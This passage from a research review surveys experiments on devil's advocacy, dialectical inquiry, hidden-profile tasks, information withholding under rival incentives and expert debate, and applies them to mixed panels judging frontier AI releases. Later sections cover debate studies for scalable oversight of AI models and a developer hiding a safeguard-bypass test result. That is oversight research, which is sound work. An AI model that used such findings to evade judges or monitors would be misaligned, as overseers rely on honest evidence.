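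The pooled experiments also had problems. Many used a task in which people learn to predict a number from several clues, which leaves little room for disagreement about what the problem is. In one, 96 undergraduates predicted a company's share price relative to its earnings from three financial ratios. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which people saw the material could affect the result, and doubted that earlier researchers had tested either method properly.

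Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the 50 years after Mason's. Case studies and field studies in companies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Part of the difference came from whether people took part actively or only read the arguments. Managers led the process in the companies, while the experiments lacked leadership. The favourable field results are hard to weigh because, as Simko notes, the researchers did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method. Devil's advocacy is the safer choice for a review that consists mainly of documents. Dialectical inquiry makes more sense when people can meet and there are two plans worth comparing.

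### When members know different things

In most of these experiments, every group member received the same information, so the results are hard to apply to a mixed AI panel, whose members hold different evidence. A developer's test result and a critic's attack could each look minor alone but alarming together. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone.

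Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested a form of dialectical inquiry on this problem. They put 84 students into groups of three and paid a bonus for each right answer. The groups chose between three flats, three shop premises or three job candidates. In the hidden profile tasks, each member knew all the bad points of the best option but only a third of its good ones, so a worse option looked best to most of them.

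Half the groups discussed the three options freely. In the other half, each member argued for one option for three minutes, regardless of their own view, then moved on to the next until everyone had defended all three. Because members rotated, each had a chance to present facts in favor of every option. Developers and critics on a mixed panel do not switch sides, so some facts may well go unmentioned.

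Groups using assigned arguments mentioned 44 percent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 percent in free discussion, and the gap widened with practice. But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7 percent of the hidden profile decisions were right, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Although members heard new facts, the group chose whatever most of them had preferred at the start in 74 of 81 cases. The procedure could still have helped a little, because with 28 groups the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement.

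Greitemeyer and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, having people share their evidence before stating a preference had not reduced the bias towards commonly known facts. The bias would presumably be harder to reduce in a mixed panel whose members arrive with public positions.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) report a more encouraging result in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. They asked teams to solve a murder mystery and gave each member a clue that the others lacked. Teams with a devil's advocate identified the culprit more successfully than teams that talked freely. In *Devil's Advocates*, Roberto (2012) describes the advocate's job as questioning assumptions, probing people's reasoning and encouraging them to think differently. The researchers did not watch the advocates, so they could not tell which of these helped. They also warn that the benefit may shrink when the information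 that everyone shares points more strongly to the wrong answer, as it did for the Munich students in the earlier experiment.

Some of the benefit of assigned opposition may come from having any structure at all. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) reached the right decision without help. When a language model facilitated the discussion, 26 of 46 (57 percent) did, although no one was assigned to oppose the rest. The figure was the same whether the model worked with individuals or with the whole group. An experiment that compares devil's advocacy only with unstructured discussion therefore cannot separate the effect of opposition from the effect of better organisation.

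Language models can also play the critic. People given the role may argue weakly for things they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The paper also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged groups' conclusions in a risk-prediction task and improved their decisions under some conditions. An AI panel could cheaply add such a critic, preferably a model other than the one under review.

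### What happens to acceptance

The best-known drawback of these procedures is that people may like the decision less, though the evidence for this is more mixed than the evidence on quality. Priem and colleagues (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, set out to show that organised conflict could make people agree more firmly. They compared 19 dialectical groups with 19 consensus groups on a realistic management problem and found the opposite of what Schweiger's teams had found.

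| Study | Compared with | How members of the conflict groups reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) | Consensus | Less satisfaction, less acceptance and less wish to go on working together |
| Schweiger and colleagues (1989) | Consensus | Less acceptance |
| Chanin and Simko | Consensus | More satisfaction, highest with dialectical inquiry |
| Priem and colleagues | Consensus | More agreement, acceptance and satisfaction |
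| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | More personal friction |
| *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* | Expert approach | More satisfaction with the process |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Expert approach | No difference in satisfaction with the outcome |

The losses all appear in comparisons with some kind of discussion. People who would otherwise receive only a recommendation seem to lose nothing, and may enjoy having more to think about. Even in comparisons with consensus, the results conflict. Chanin and Simko used the same questionnaire as the 1986 study and reported that participants found the debates exhilarating. Their groups ran a company over several rounds and saw the results of their arguments, which may be more satisfying than handing in a case analysis. In the 1989 study, members' reactions improved with practice under all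 three methods. Loss of acceptance is therefore a real risk for a panel, but not a certainty.

Low agreement can also do harm. *Effects of Consensus and Devil's Advocacy on Strategic Decision-Making* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1993) found that groups with high consensus generally performed better than those with low consensus. Devil's advocacy increased commitment to the decision only in the high-consensus groups. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined the results of 78 articles on disagreement among top managers. Such disagreement damaged relationships and disrupted the exchange of information that is supposed to be its main benefit. The paper concluded that disagreement had negative effects on companies. Some of that link may run the other way, since managers of a struggling company have more to disagree about.

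These findings are awkward for a mixed panel, which is divided by design. Devil's advocacy seems best suited to a group that agrees too easily, such as a panel of like-minded safety engineers. If the developer and the critic already disagree about whether attackers can get past the safeguards, appointing someone to dispute the point adds little. A devil's advocate would be more useful for challenging what all the parties take for granted. For example, they may all assume that a model that refuses dangerous requests in a test will also refuse them in long conversations, and none of them has a reason to raise the issue.

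Dialectical exchange, a variation that Simko tested, might suit the points that do divide the panel. Two subgroups each develop a plan and then swap, so that each has to argue for the other's recommendations. It performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry and better than consensus, with significantly less perceived conflict among members. Simko helped devise the method, so an independent test would be more convincing. The method would also be harder to use with real stakes, because a developer asked to argue for blocking its own model could do it badly on purpose. The other side would at least notice which of its arguments the developer had left out.

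Whether low acceptance is a harm depends partly on what members are unsure about. Suppose a panel approves ten models, and two later turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Members who felt 95 percent sure of each approval after a friendly discussion were overconfident. If a hard debate had left them 80 percent sure, they would have accepted the decisions less, but their confidence would have matched the share of approvals that were sound. The managers in the 1989 study rethought their assumptions more and accepted the decision less, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because nobody could check their doubts against what later happened.

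Honest doubt does not explain well why the students in 1986 were less keen to keep working with their group, since a person can be unsure of a verdict and still be glad to serve with the same colleagues again. Nor does it explain the personal friction in the murder mystery teams. These effects are more clearly harmful, particularly for a panel that needs the same few specialists for the next model. A panel could distinguish doubt from reluctance to work together by asking members how likely the safeguards are to fail within six months and, separately, whether they would serve again.

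It also matters whose acceptance is low. In a company, the managers who doubt a plan usually have to carry it out, whereas after an AI review most of that work falls to the developer. A critic who signs the report with reservations may lead outsiders to trust the verdict less, but this does not weaken the safeguards. A developer that resents a condition can do more damage. For example, if the panel asks for a second attack test, the developer could hire a small team for a week and report that it had complied.

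## Experiments in which members really disagree

A critic on a mixed AI panel will usually believe the argument they make, whereas an assigned critic can drop it when the meeting ends. In the main experiment on sincere dissent, groups whose members disagreed chose correctly more often than like-minded groups, even when nobody began with the right answer. In other experiments, sincere dissenters did more than devil's advocates to make people weigh both sides. But everyone in the main experiment stood to gain from a right answer, which may not be true of a developer and its critics.

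### A right answer that nobody can see alone

Most of this research uses the hidden profile task from Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). One of their examples translates easily to a release decision. Suppose seven facts favour restricting a model to vetted customers and four facts, all equally persuasive, favour releasing it to everyone. The facts reach a panel of three like this:

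| | Facts all three know | Facts only one member knows | Facts each member has | Facts the panel has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For restricting | 1 | 6 (two per member) | 3 | 7 |
| For releasing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the three members knows four reasons to release and three to restrict, so they all arrive in favour of release. If they pooled what they knew, they would find seven reasons to restrict.

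Discussion may not correct the mistake, because a fact that all three members know has three chances of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has one. If each member has a one-in-four chance of mentioning a given fact, the panel will hear on average 2.3 of the four reasons to release and 2.1 of the seven reasons to restrict. Stasser and Titus also expected people to bring up facts that support their existing preference, which would tilt the discussion further towards release.

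They tested this on students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose A, but 18 percent did when each member saw only two of A's good points. Discussion mostly strengthened the mistaken preferences. In groups where everyone's information favoured candidate B, 61 percent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent did afterwards.

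Stasser and Titus thought conflict might help, so in some groups they gave two members information that favoured B and two members information that favoured C. Two of these 17 groups (12 percent) chose A, compared with five of the 21 groups (24 percent) whose information all favoured B. The difference is too small to show that conflict did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. All seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

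### Groups formed from people who disagreed

Giving people different facts did not reliably make them disagree. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups in Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment had the intended mix of preferences.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002), in *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, found a benefit from disagreement when three-person groups chose among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups in which everyone preferred a different candidate chose the right one, compared with 5 percent of groups with a single dissenter and none of the like-minded groups. But if three people prefer three different candidates, one of them must prefer the right one, and that person might have persuaded the others without any help from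 the disagreement itself.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a fourth candidate. They asked students to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But each student saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. In a trial of the material, only 11 percent preferred C.

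The students studied the facts, wrote down their choice and gave back the sheets. The researchers then put them into groups of three according to what they had written, so the disagreement was real. Another set of groups received all the information. Of the 135 groups:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
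| Members disagreed and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Picking one of the four candidates at random would be right 25 percent of the time. The like-minded groups did much worse because their information was misleading and nobody objected. Disagreement among members who were all initially wrong raised accuracy to about chance, but three-quarters of these groups still hired the wrong pilot.

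The evidence for that improvement is also weak. The difference between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more like-minded group had chosen C, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.11, which researchers would normally treat as inconclusive.

Including one person who correctly preferred C made a larger and more certain difference (p = 0.001). These people knew no more than their colleagues and could not prove their case alone, since each had seen as many bad points about C as good ones. Once the others added what they knew, the group could see that C was best. However, the researchers could not randomly assign who would prefer C, so part of the effect may come from the students themselves. Those who saw C's merits early may have been better judges or more persuasive.

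Groups with one dissenter found the right answer about as often as groups in which all three members disagreed (20 of 46 groups against 18 of 42). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still recommend a wide spread of views, because lone dissenters in real organisations often keep quiet. It also makes it more likely that at least one member starts with the right answer. If 11 percent of suitable people would find the right answer on their own, a panel of three chosen at random has about a 30 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of six has about a 50 percent chance.

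### What disagreement did to the discussion

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with about 15 for like-minded groups. They covered 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent, and their members learned nearly twice as many facts from each other. In one like-minded group, members mentioned no facts and hired the candidate after finding that their preferences matched.

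Discussions were also less one-sided in groups that disagreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how much members favoured facts that supported their own candidate when they repeated earlier points, with 0.5 meaning no bias. Like-minded groups scored 0.65, and groups that disagreed scored 0.54. The scores for repeating facts that everyone already knew were almost the same.

The researchers used mediation analysis to check whether these changes explained the better decisions. This method tests whether the link between a cause and a result shrinks once the analyst accounts for a step in between, in this case how much a group talked about C. They compared like-minded groups with groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong at first. Accounting for talk about C reduced the link between disagreement and a correct choice from 0.24 to 0.06, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.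 In a second analysis, they found that the groups that disagreed talked more about C mainly because they discussed all the candidates more intensively. Less biased discussion also seemed to contribute, but it explained nothing extra once the researchers accounted for intensity.

The analysis is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. A group that starts to notice C's strengths will talk more about C, so the added discussion may be partly a result of noticing those strengths, as well as a cause.

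More discussion is probably not enough by itself to improve a panel's decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups, most with five members, to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had a human or language-model facilitator, and others had none. Groups with a language-model facilitator shared more information, mainly because the quietest members contributed more, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved decisions. A language-model facilitator did improve decisions in the 2026 experiment described in the last section, so the result may depend on the task. Still, a panel chair who gets everyone to speak may not replace members who disagree.

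One reason is that people can hear a fact and discount it. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) gave 30 groups a slightly changed version of the pilot task, first training some of them about common biases. The training led groups to discuss more facts but did not improve their choices. Good decisions were associated with how individual members weighed the facts, especially those that counted against their own favourite.

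Disagreement also helped less in Klocke's groups. It improved decisions only among the ten groups without training, and the statistical evidence for this was weak. Members who disagreed mentioned more facts in favour of their own candidate, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had found more balanced discussion. Klocke suggests that strength of preference explains the difference. In the 2006 experiment everyone saw the same balance of good and bad points, so most preferences were probably mild, while Klocke gave each member facts that clearly favoured one candidate. Even so, in the groups that disagreed, more of the candidates had a defender and members privately weighed the evidence more evenly.

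A developer and a critic who have both taken public positions are likely to behave more like Klocke's participants. Each will argue one side, and the panel will benefit only if the other members listen to both.

### Dissenters who mean it and dissenters who play a part

Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran two experiments that kept the arguments the same and changed only whether the dissenter meant them. Nemeth describes the first in *How to Make the Best Decisions*, published by Spirituality & Health. Four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. Each believed the other three were writing the messages on the screen, but the messages were scripted. In some groups one person seemed sincerely to want a high sum, while in others the experimenter had supposedly asked that person to play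 devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held, although the exercise was meant to make them doubt it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested three versions of the devil's advocate role. The group either did not know the advocate's own view, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the argument. None of these versions significantly improved the number or quality of solutions that participants later proposed for a management problem, but a sincere dissenter using the same script did. The failure of the advocate who believed the argument is surprising, because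 only the experimenter's request distinguished that person from the sincere dissenter. Nemeth attributes the difference to how people treat a role-player, partly because nobody can persuade one.

An organiser who has recruited a real critic of the industry should therefore avoid introducing them as the panel's devil's advocate. The finding may also apply to company representatives. If a developer's employee is there to argue for release, other members may assume the employee is only doing their job and look for counterarguments, even when the employee is sincere. The experiments did not test this, because Nemeth's dissenters were not representing an employer.

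Both experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not whether a group decided correctly. The scripted advocates also could not respond to what anyone said. That may be why devil's advocacy looks worse here than in many of the business-case experiments, where the advocate could criticize the weak points of a particular plan.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared sincere and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others were split two to one, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how much the groups favoured information that supported their preferred option. A real split reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Members' confidence was an important part of the explanation, since people who are less sure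 they are right have more reason to look for evidence that they are wrong.

This matters for a panel that can ask for more tests. Members who all favour release might request another month of reassuring monitoring data, even though a new attack test would be more likely to change their minds.

The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep backing a failing choice. Groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. Similarly, if an AI panel approved a model whose safeguards later began to fail, members who had voted for approval might not want to reverse it. An assigned critic could help, even on an already divided panel. But less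 escalation is not always better, since a single early failure may be bad luck.

### How a frontier AI panel would differ

These groups were small. A lone dissenter in a group of three gets more time to speak and is harder to outvote than one on a panel of twelve. The 2006 experiment also did not include two equal camps, though a four-seat panel could easily divide that way, with the developer and a commercial user against the regulator and a critic. Stasser and Titus tried to create two camps and saw no gain, but their method often failed to produce them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think equal camps may influence each other differently than a majority and a single dissenter do.

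Many of the participants were students, but experience does not seem to prevent the basic mistake. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, divided into 47 groups. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate. Most chose the candidate the majority had initially preferred, and members were satisfied with how they had decided. Assigning each member a candidate to defend did not help, nor did listing pros and cons. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosing two invented cases also raised facts they all knew sooner and more often than facts only one of them had.

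The pilot task had one right answer, and the researchers told the groups so. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, suggested that people may overlook fewer facts when they believe the evidence can settle the question. Members of an AI panel can often attribute a disagreement to different values and stop looking for evidence. The experiments therefore apply better to a narrow question, such as whether a fix blocks a known attack, than to whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

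Members were also together only briefly (a whole session in 2006 took about 100 minutes) and had no reason to worry about working together again. Samba and colleagues found harmful effects when a company's top managers disagreed over strategy. According to a summary by InnovationMap, a Houston news site, managers who feel they have just been in a fight withdraw into their camps and stop taking in new information. But knowing each other can help. In a murder mystery task, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the clues were divided. A standing AI panel might get better or worse at pooling evidence, depending on whether its members come to trust one another.

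The most important difference between the pilot experiment and a mixed panel is the reward. In the experiment, every member of a group that chose C entered a draw for a music voucher. A student who gave up a favourite candidate lost nothing and might win something, so the members disagreed but wanted the same thing. *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, a review of hidden profile research, questions the usual assumption that group members cooperate like this. To make the task more like a mixed panel, the researchers would have had to promise one student a voucher only if the group hired candidate A. That student would have had good reason to keep quiet about A's faults, even after realising that C was the better pilot.

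## Experiments in which members have rival interests

Experiments that give group members rival incentives are the closest laboratory match to a mixed panel, because members gain from different outcomes and hold facts that the others lack. When the rivals also made the decision, many withheld useful facts or stuck to their first answer, and some lied. Opposed advocates were more useful when they had to persuade a separate decision-maker.

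### A race to name the driver

Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, gave three-person groups of French students a hidden profile task about a road accident. The suspects were a 53-year-old man, his 17-year-old son, a 27-year-old woman and a motorcyclist. All three members received the same 19 facts, and each received three private facts that pointed to one of the adults. One member learned that the culprit was driving a car, which cleared the motorcyclist. Another learned that the culprit was under 30, which cleared the father, and the third learned that the culprit was a man, which cleared the woman. The son was the only suspect who fitted all three of these facts.

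Toma and Butera ran an experiment with 30 groups and then repeated it with 28 more. They told half the groups to find the best answer together. In the other half, each member's goal was to outperform the others by being first with the best answer. Members knew which of their facts were private, so they could withhold them on purpose. The discussion ended when someone was ready to answer, and that person wrote the name where the others could not see it. Nobody earned any money.

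| | Original: cooperating | Original: competing | Repeat: cooperating | Repeat: competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts as a share of all facts mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Times members ruled out a suspect one of them had favoured | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which all three members named the son | 93% | 33% | 85% | 22% |
| Groups in which at least one member did | 93% | 60% | 85% | 50% |

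Competing members mentioned about as many common facts as cooperating members did, but far fewer private ones. Toma and Butera suspect that competing members repeated what everyone knew in order to look cooperative.

In both experiments, however, the statistical analysis linked the worse decisions more to members' reluctance to rule out suspects than to the withheld facts. Competing members have little reason to correct a rival's mistake, and giving up a favourite suspect can feel like losing. In the repeat experiment, they were also more suspicious of each other, which largely explained both the withholding and the reluctance.

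Competing groups talked for about 131 seconds, compared with 216 for cooperating groups, which could explain part of the gap. Toma and Butera reply that the first proposal in cooperating groups also came after about 131 seconds. But the other two members of those groups then had time to think the proposal over, so the last row of the table, which still favours cooperation, is probably the fairer comparison.

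Competing members reported little tension and opposition in their group. On a scale from 1 to 9, their average rating was 2.0 in the original experiment and 3.2 in the repeat. A polite panel could therefore have the same problem.

Everyone in the race wanted to know who the culprit was, and nobody gained from blaming a particular suspect. A mixed panel is different because a developer may already know the answer and prefer that the panel never finds it.

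### Naming someone as the expert

A panel chair would probably introduce the developer's representative as the person who knows the model best. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) tested a similar introduction in *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*. They gave the accident task to 144 students and, in half the groups, announced that each member had extra information about one of the suspects. These members were experts only by label and had no real training.

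When members were cooperating, named experts mentioned 93 percent of their private facts, compared with 83 percent in groups without named experts. When members were competing, the figures were 45 and 63 percent. The difference under competition narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but there was stronger evidence that naming experts had opposite effects in the two settings (p < 0.01).

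Competing members labelled as experts also rated their colleagues as less competent than competing members without the label did. Toma and colleagues suggest that the label gave people a status to defend. The label made no detectable difference to the final answers, which depended almost entirely on whether the goal was to cooperate or compete. Cooperating groups succeeded 91 percent of the time and competing groups 4 percent.

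### Concealing and lying

A person who leaves out a fact may think it unimportant. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, removed this ambiguity by telling participants how important each piece of information was. According to *Information sharing as strategic behaviour* (Bălău and Utz, 2016), each participant had 12 pieces, six private and six public, with half labelled important, and could reveal, withhold or falsify any of them.

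The review *Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making* (Toma and Butera, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants had to photograph celebrities and needed to know when and where each would appear. Some participants earned a reward for the group's photographs and others only for their own. Those with a shared reward honestly revealed their private and important information. Those with an individual reward shared less of it and lied more, especially about what only they knew.

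Bălău and Utz found a similar pattern, though they did not measure lying. In their experiment, 125 students received 28 facts about the theft of the Mona Lisa. Some expected €39 each if their group solved the mystery, while others expected that only the member who solved it would be paid. Students with a shared reward passed on an average of 3.9 of their 14 private facts, compared with 2.3 for those with an individual reward. The number of public facts they shared did not differ significantly between the two reward conditions.

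The display format and the time limit also affected how many private facts students shared. When the screen sorted and labelled the facts, students with a shared reward passed on 4.5 private facts, compared with 2.3 for those with an individual reward. When students had to open folders to find the facts, the gap was not significant. The clearer display made almost no difference to students with an individual reward. Similarly, a standard reporting form may help a developer that wants to be open but not make a reluctant one disclose more. Students with a ten-minute limit shared 2.2 private facts, compared with 4.0 for those without one, which suggests that panels that have to report quickly may also share less.

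Suppose a developer's internal test has found a way past its model's safeguards, and nobody else on the panel has seen the result. On this evidence, the developer might talk freely about published benchmark scores and say little about the test. It might also let the panel spend time on a critic's mistaken theory about some other weakness. Outright lying seems less likely than in the laboratory, because a false statement about a safety test can bring legal penalties and a former employee may later expose it.

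The panel would also depend more on one member than the student groups did. In the accident task, a member who stayed silent withheld three of the group's nine private facts, whereas a developer could withhold nearly all of the evidence from internal testing.

Removing rival interests would not make every member share what they know. *Intentional information withholding in cooperative groups* (Smith and Coll, 2026) reports that people sometimes withhold facts they know would help their own group, and that incivility encourages this.

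### Pay that depends on the verdict

In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, Le Quement and Marcin (2016) came closer to a mixed panel by paying members according to the committee's decision. Three people had to decide whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Each saw one ball from it, which matched the jar's colour 70 percent of the time. They all announced a colour at the same time, truthfully or not, and then voted.

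In terms of a release decision, a member who leans towards release earns 160 points if the panel releases a safe model, 40 if it blocks a dangerous one, and 10 if it makes a mistake. For a member who leans towards blocking, the 160 and the 40 are swapped. Each member sees one test result that is right 70 percent of the time.

If two results point to danger and one to safety, there is a 70 percent chance that the model is dangerous. The member who leans towards release then expects 55 points from releasing it (0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 10) and 31 from blocking it (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10). This member would agree to block the model only if all three results pointed to danger, while a member who leans towards blocking would block it if just one did.

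Rival interests give members a reason to lie. If one member leans towards release and the other two lean towards blocking, a single report of danger will block the model. The first member's report therefore changes the outcome only when the other two results are clean, in which case the model is probably safe. So that member does better by reporting a clean result whatever the test showed. Standard theory predicts that the other two will expect this and ignore the report.

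In the experiment, about 80 percent of participants told the truth. An average of 17 percent across committees with mixed and uniform interests consistently lied when their evidence went against the side they leaned towards. The others believed them, even though everyone knew which way each member leaned. The liars were more likely to vote in their own financial interest, which suggests that they understood the game better.

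If 17 percent of potential members would lie in this way, a randomly chosen panel of four has about a 53 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of twelve about an 89 percent chance. Professional representatives of a company or a campaign probably understand their interests better than students do, so the true chance could be higher. But it could also be lower, because professionals have reputations to lose and the students' messages were nearly anonymous.

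Perhaps so many people were honest because they had to announce something. In the accident task, a member could hold back a fact by not mentioning it, but here the only way to hide a result was to lie. A panel could therefore ask a developer a direct question, such as whether any tester got past the safeguards in the last month, instead of inviting it to present whatever it thinks relevant.

Other members also have to decide how far to trust the best-informed person. Morton and Tyran, in *Corruption in Committees*, studied votes in which an expert might be corrupt, and found that less informed members became less willing to abstain and leave the decision to the expert. This helped the committee use its information better when corruption was unlikely, but when corruption was likely, the extra votes could not make up for the bad advice. Some suspicion of the developer may therefore help a panel,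 but it cannot replace missing test results.

### Different preferences and personal friction

Members can also disagree when their rewards don't conflict. Boyle, Hanlon and Russo (2011), in *The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions*, gave members of four-person groups a preference for one of two business investments, then asked each group to choose between them. There was no right answer, so the researchers measured how far people interpreted new information in favour of whichever investment was ahead.

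Groups with opposed preferences showed less of this bias than individuals working alone, and groups without built-in conflict showed the most. Bias was close to zero until a group agreed, then rose steadily. An AI risk panel could apply this by reading the remaining test results before asking members for a provisional verdict. The result supports mixing opinions on a panel, but it doesn't show what would have happened if half the members had owned shares in one of the investments.

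Disagreement is less useful once it turns personal. *Task conflict, information processing, and decision-making* (De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers, 2013) found that people in a dispute about the task held on to poor first choices more stubbornly when there was also personal friction, and relied selectively on information that supported those choices. In an AI review, a critic who has publicly accused a company of recklessness may dismiss a sound test because the company ran it, and the company may dismiss a real attack because the critic found it.

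*The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), an earlier meta-analysis of 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, found that personal conflict and conflict over how to organise the work were consistently associated with worse outcomes. Disagreement about the task itself was not strongly associated with worse performance. As in the research on top managers, failure may have caused some of the conflict.

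### Advocates before a judge

In the experiments on withholding, the rivals also made the decisions. Other researchers separated the two roles and got better results. In Plott and Llewellyn, *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee*, a committee of five voted on two public goods without knowing which choices would suit them. Two experts who did know advised the committee but had no vote, and the committee knew that they had opposite biases. The experts did not tell the truth, yet the committee decided as if it had their information. Knowing each expert's bias presumably helped members infer the truth from the advice.

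*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested competing experts who gave evidence to jurors. Competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise. But in *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), hearing both experts did not bring less sophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones. A judge who cannot follow the technical dispute may also end up trusting neither side.

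Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI oversight in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered hard questions about a text they had not read. Two people who had read it argued before the judge, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and could show short quotations from the text. For comparison, other judges heard from a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time.

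Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultations, and debates were about a third shorter. In consultations, 52 percent of judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46 percent of errors came from mistakes by the debater defending the right answer. More skilful speakers should make fewer such mistakes in a debate but become better at obscuring evidence when nobody opposes them. A regulator who reads only a developer's report is in a similar position to the judges who heard a consultant.

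Later studies used language models as the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were 88 percent accurate with debate and 60 percent accurate without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges across a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than a single consultant. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

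Like the hidden profile results, these gains apply most directly to factual disputes, such as whether a test log supports a developer's summary of it.

### What depends on who decides

Self-interest can lead people to withhold facts or to share them, depending on who decides. In the accident race, a member who shared a useful fact helped two rivals to win, whereas a debater who withheld one would only weaken their own case.

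A separate judge also reduces the damage stubbornness does. Competing students went wrong largely because they refused to rule out suspects, and a developer with a vote can spoil a decision in a similar way by refusing to change its mind. An advocate can be just as stubborn without spoiling the decision, as long as the judge hears and understands the other side's objection.

A neutral judge helps much less when only one side knows a damaging fact, as the formal models also predicted. In the 2023 debates, both speakers had read the text, so either could quote a passage that the other preferred to leave out. To reproduce those conditions, an AI panel would have to give the critic access to the developer's test records as well as a chance to reply.

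No experiment here gave the same people the same facts and changed only who made the decision. The race and the debates differed in many other ways, including what counted as winning. *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004) provides more direct evidence because it varied the decision-maker's motives. Participants could give true or false information to a decision-maker whose choice would affect them both. They gave less accurate and more false information to a competitive decision-maker than to a cooperative one. The difference was larger among participants who generally cared about other people's outcomes, so the lying was not confined to selfish people.

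This matters for frontier AI because the developer usually makes the release decision. A critic who expects the developer to bury a finding may hold back details or exaggerate the danger. A developer could treat a regulator the same way if it thought the regulator was looking for an excuse to block the release. A judge can get honest evidence from both sides only if it has no stake in the verdict and both sides believe it has none.

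## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk were brought together

Since 2022, researchers have organised several long exchanges between people who disagree about AI risk. These participants already held opposing views, whereas in the experiments with rival incentives, researchers created the opposition by paying people differently. After weeks of well-run discussion, the two sides' estimates of the risk of catastrophe had hardly changed, though they could state each other's arguments and had identified some evidence that would change their minds. They had no right answer to discover, unlike the group that had to choose a pilot.

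### Why opponents might harden, and allies too

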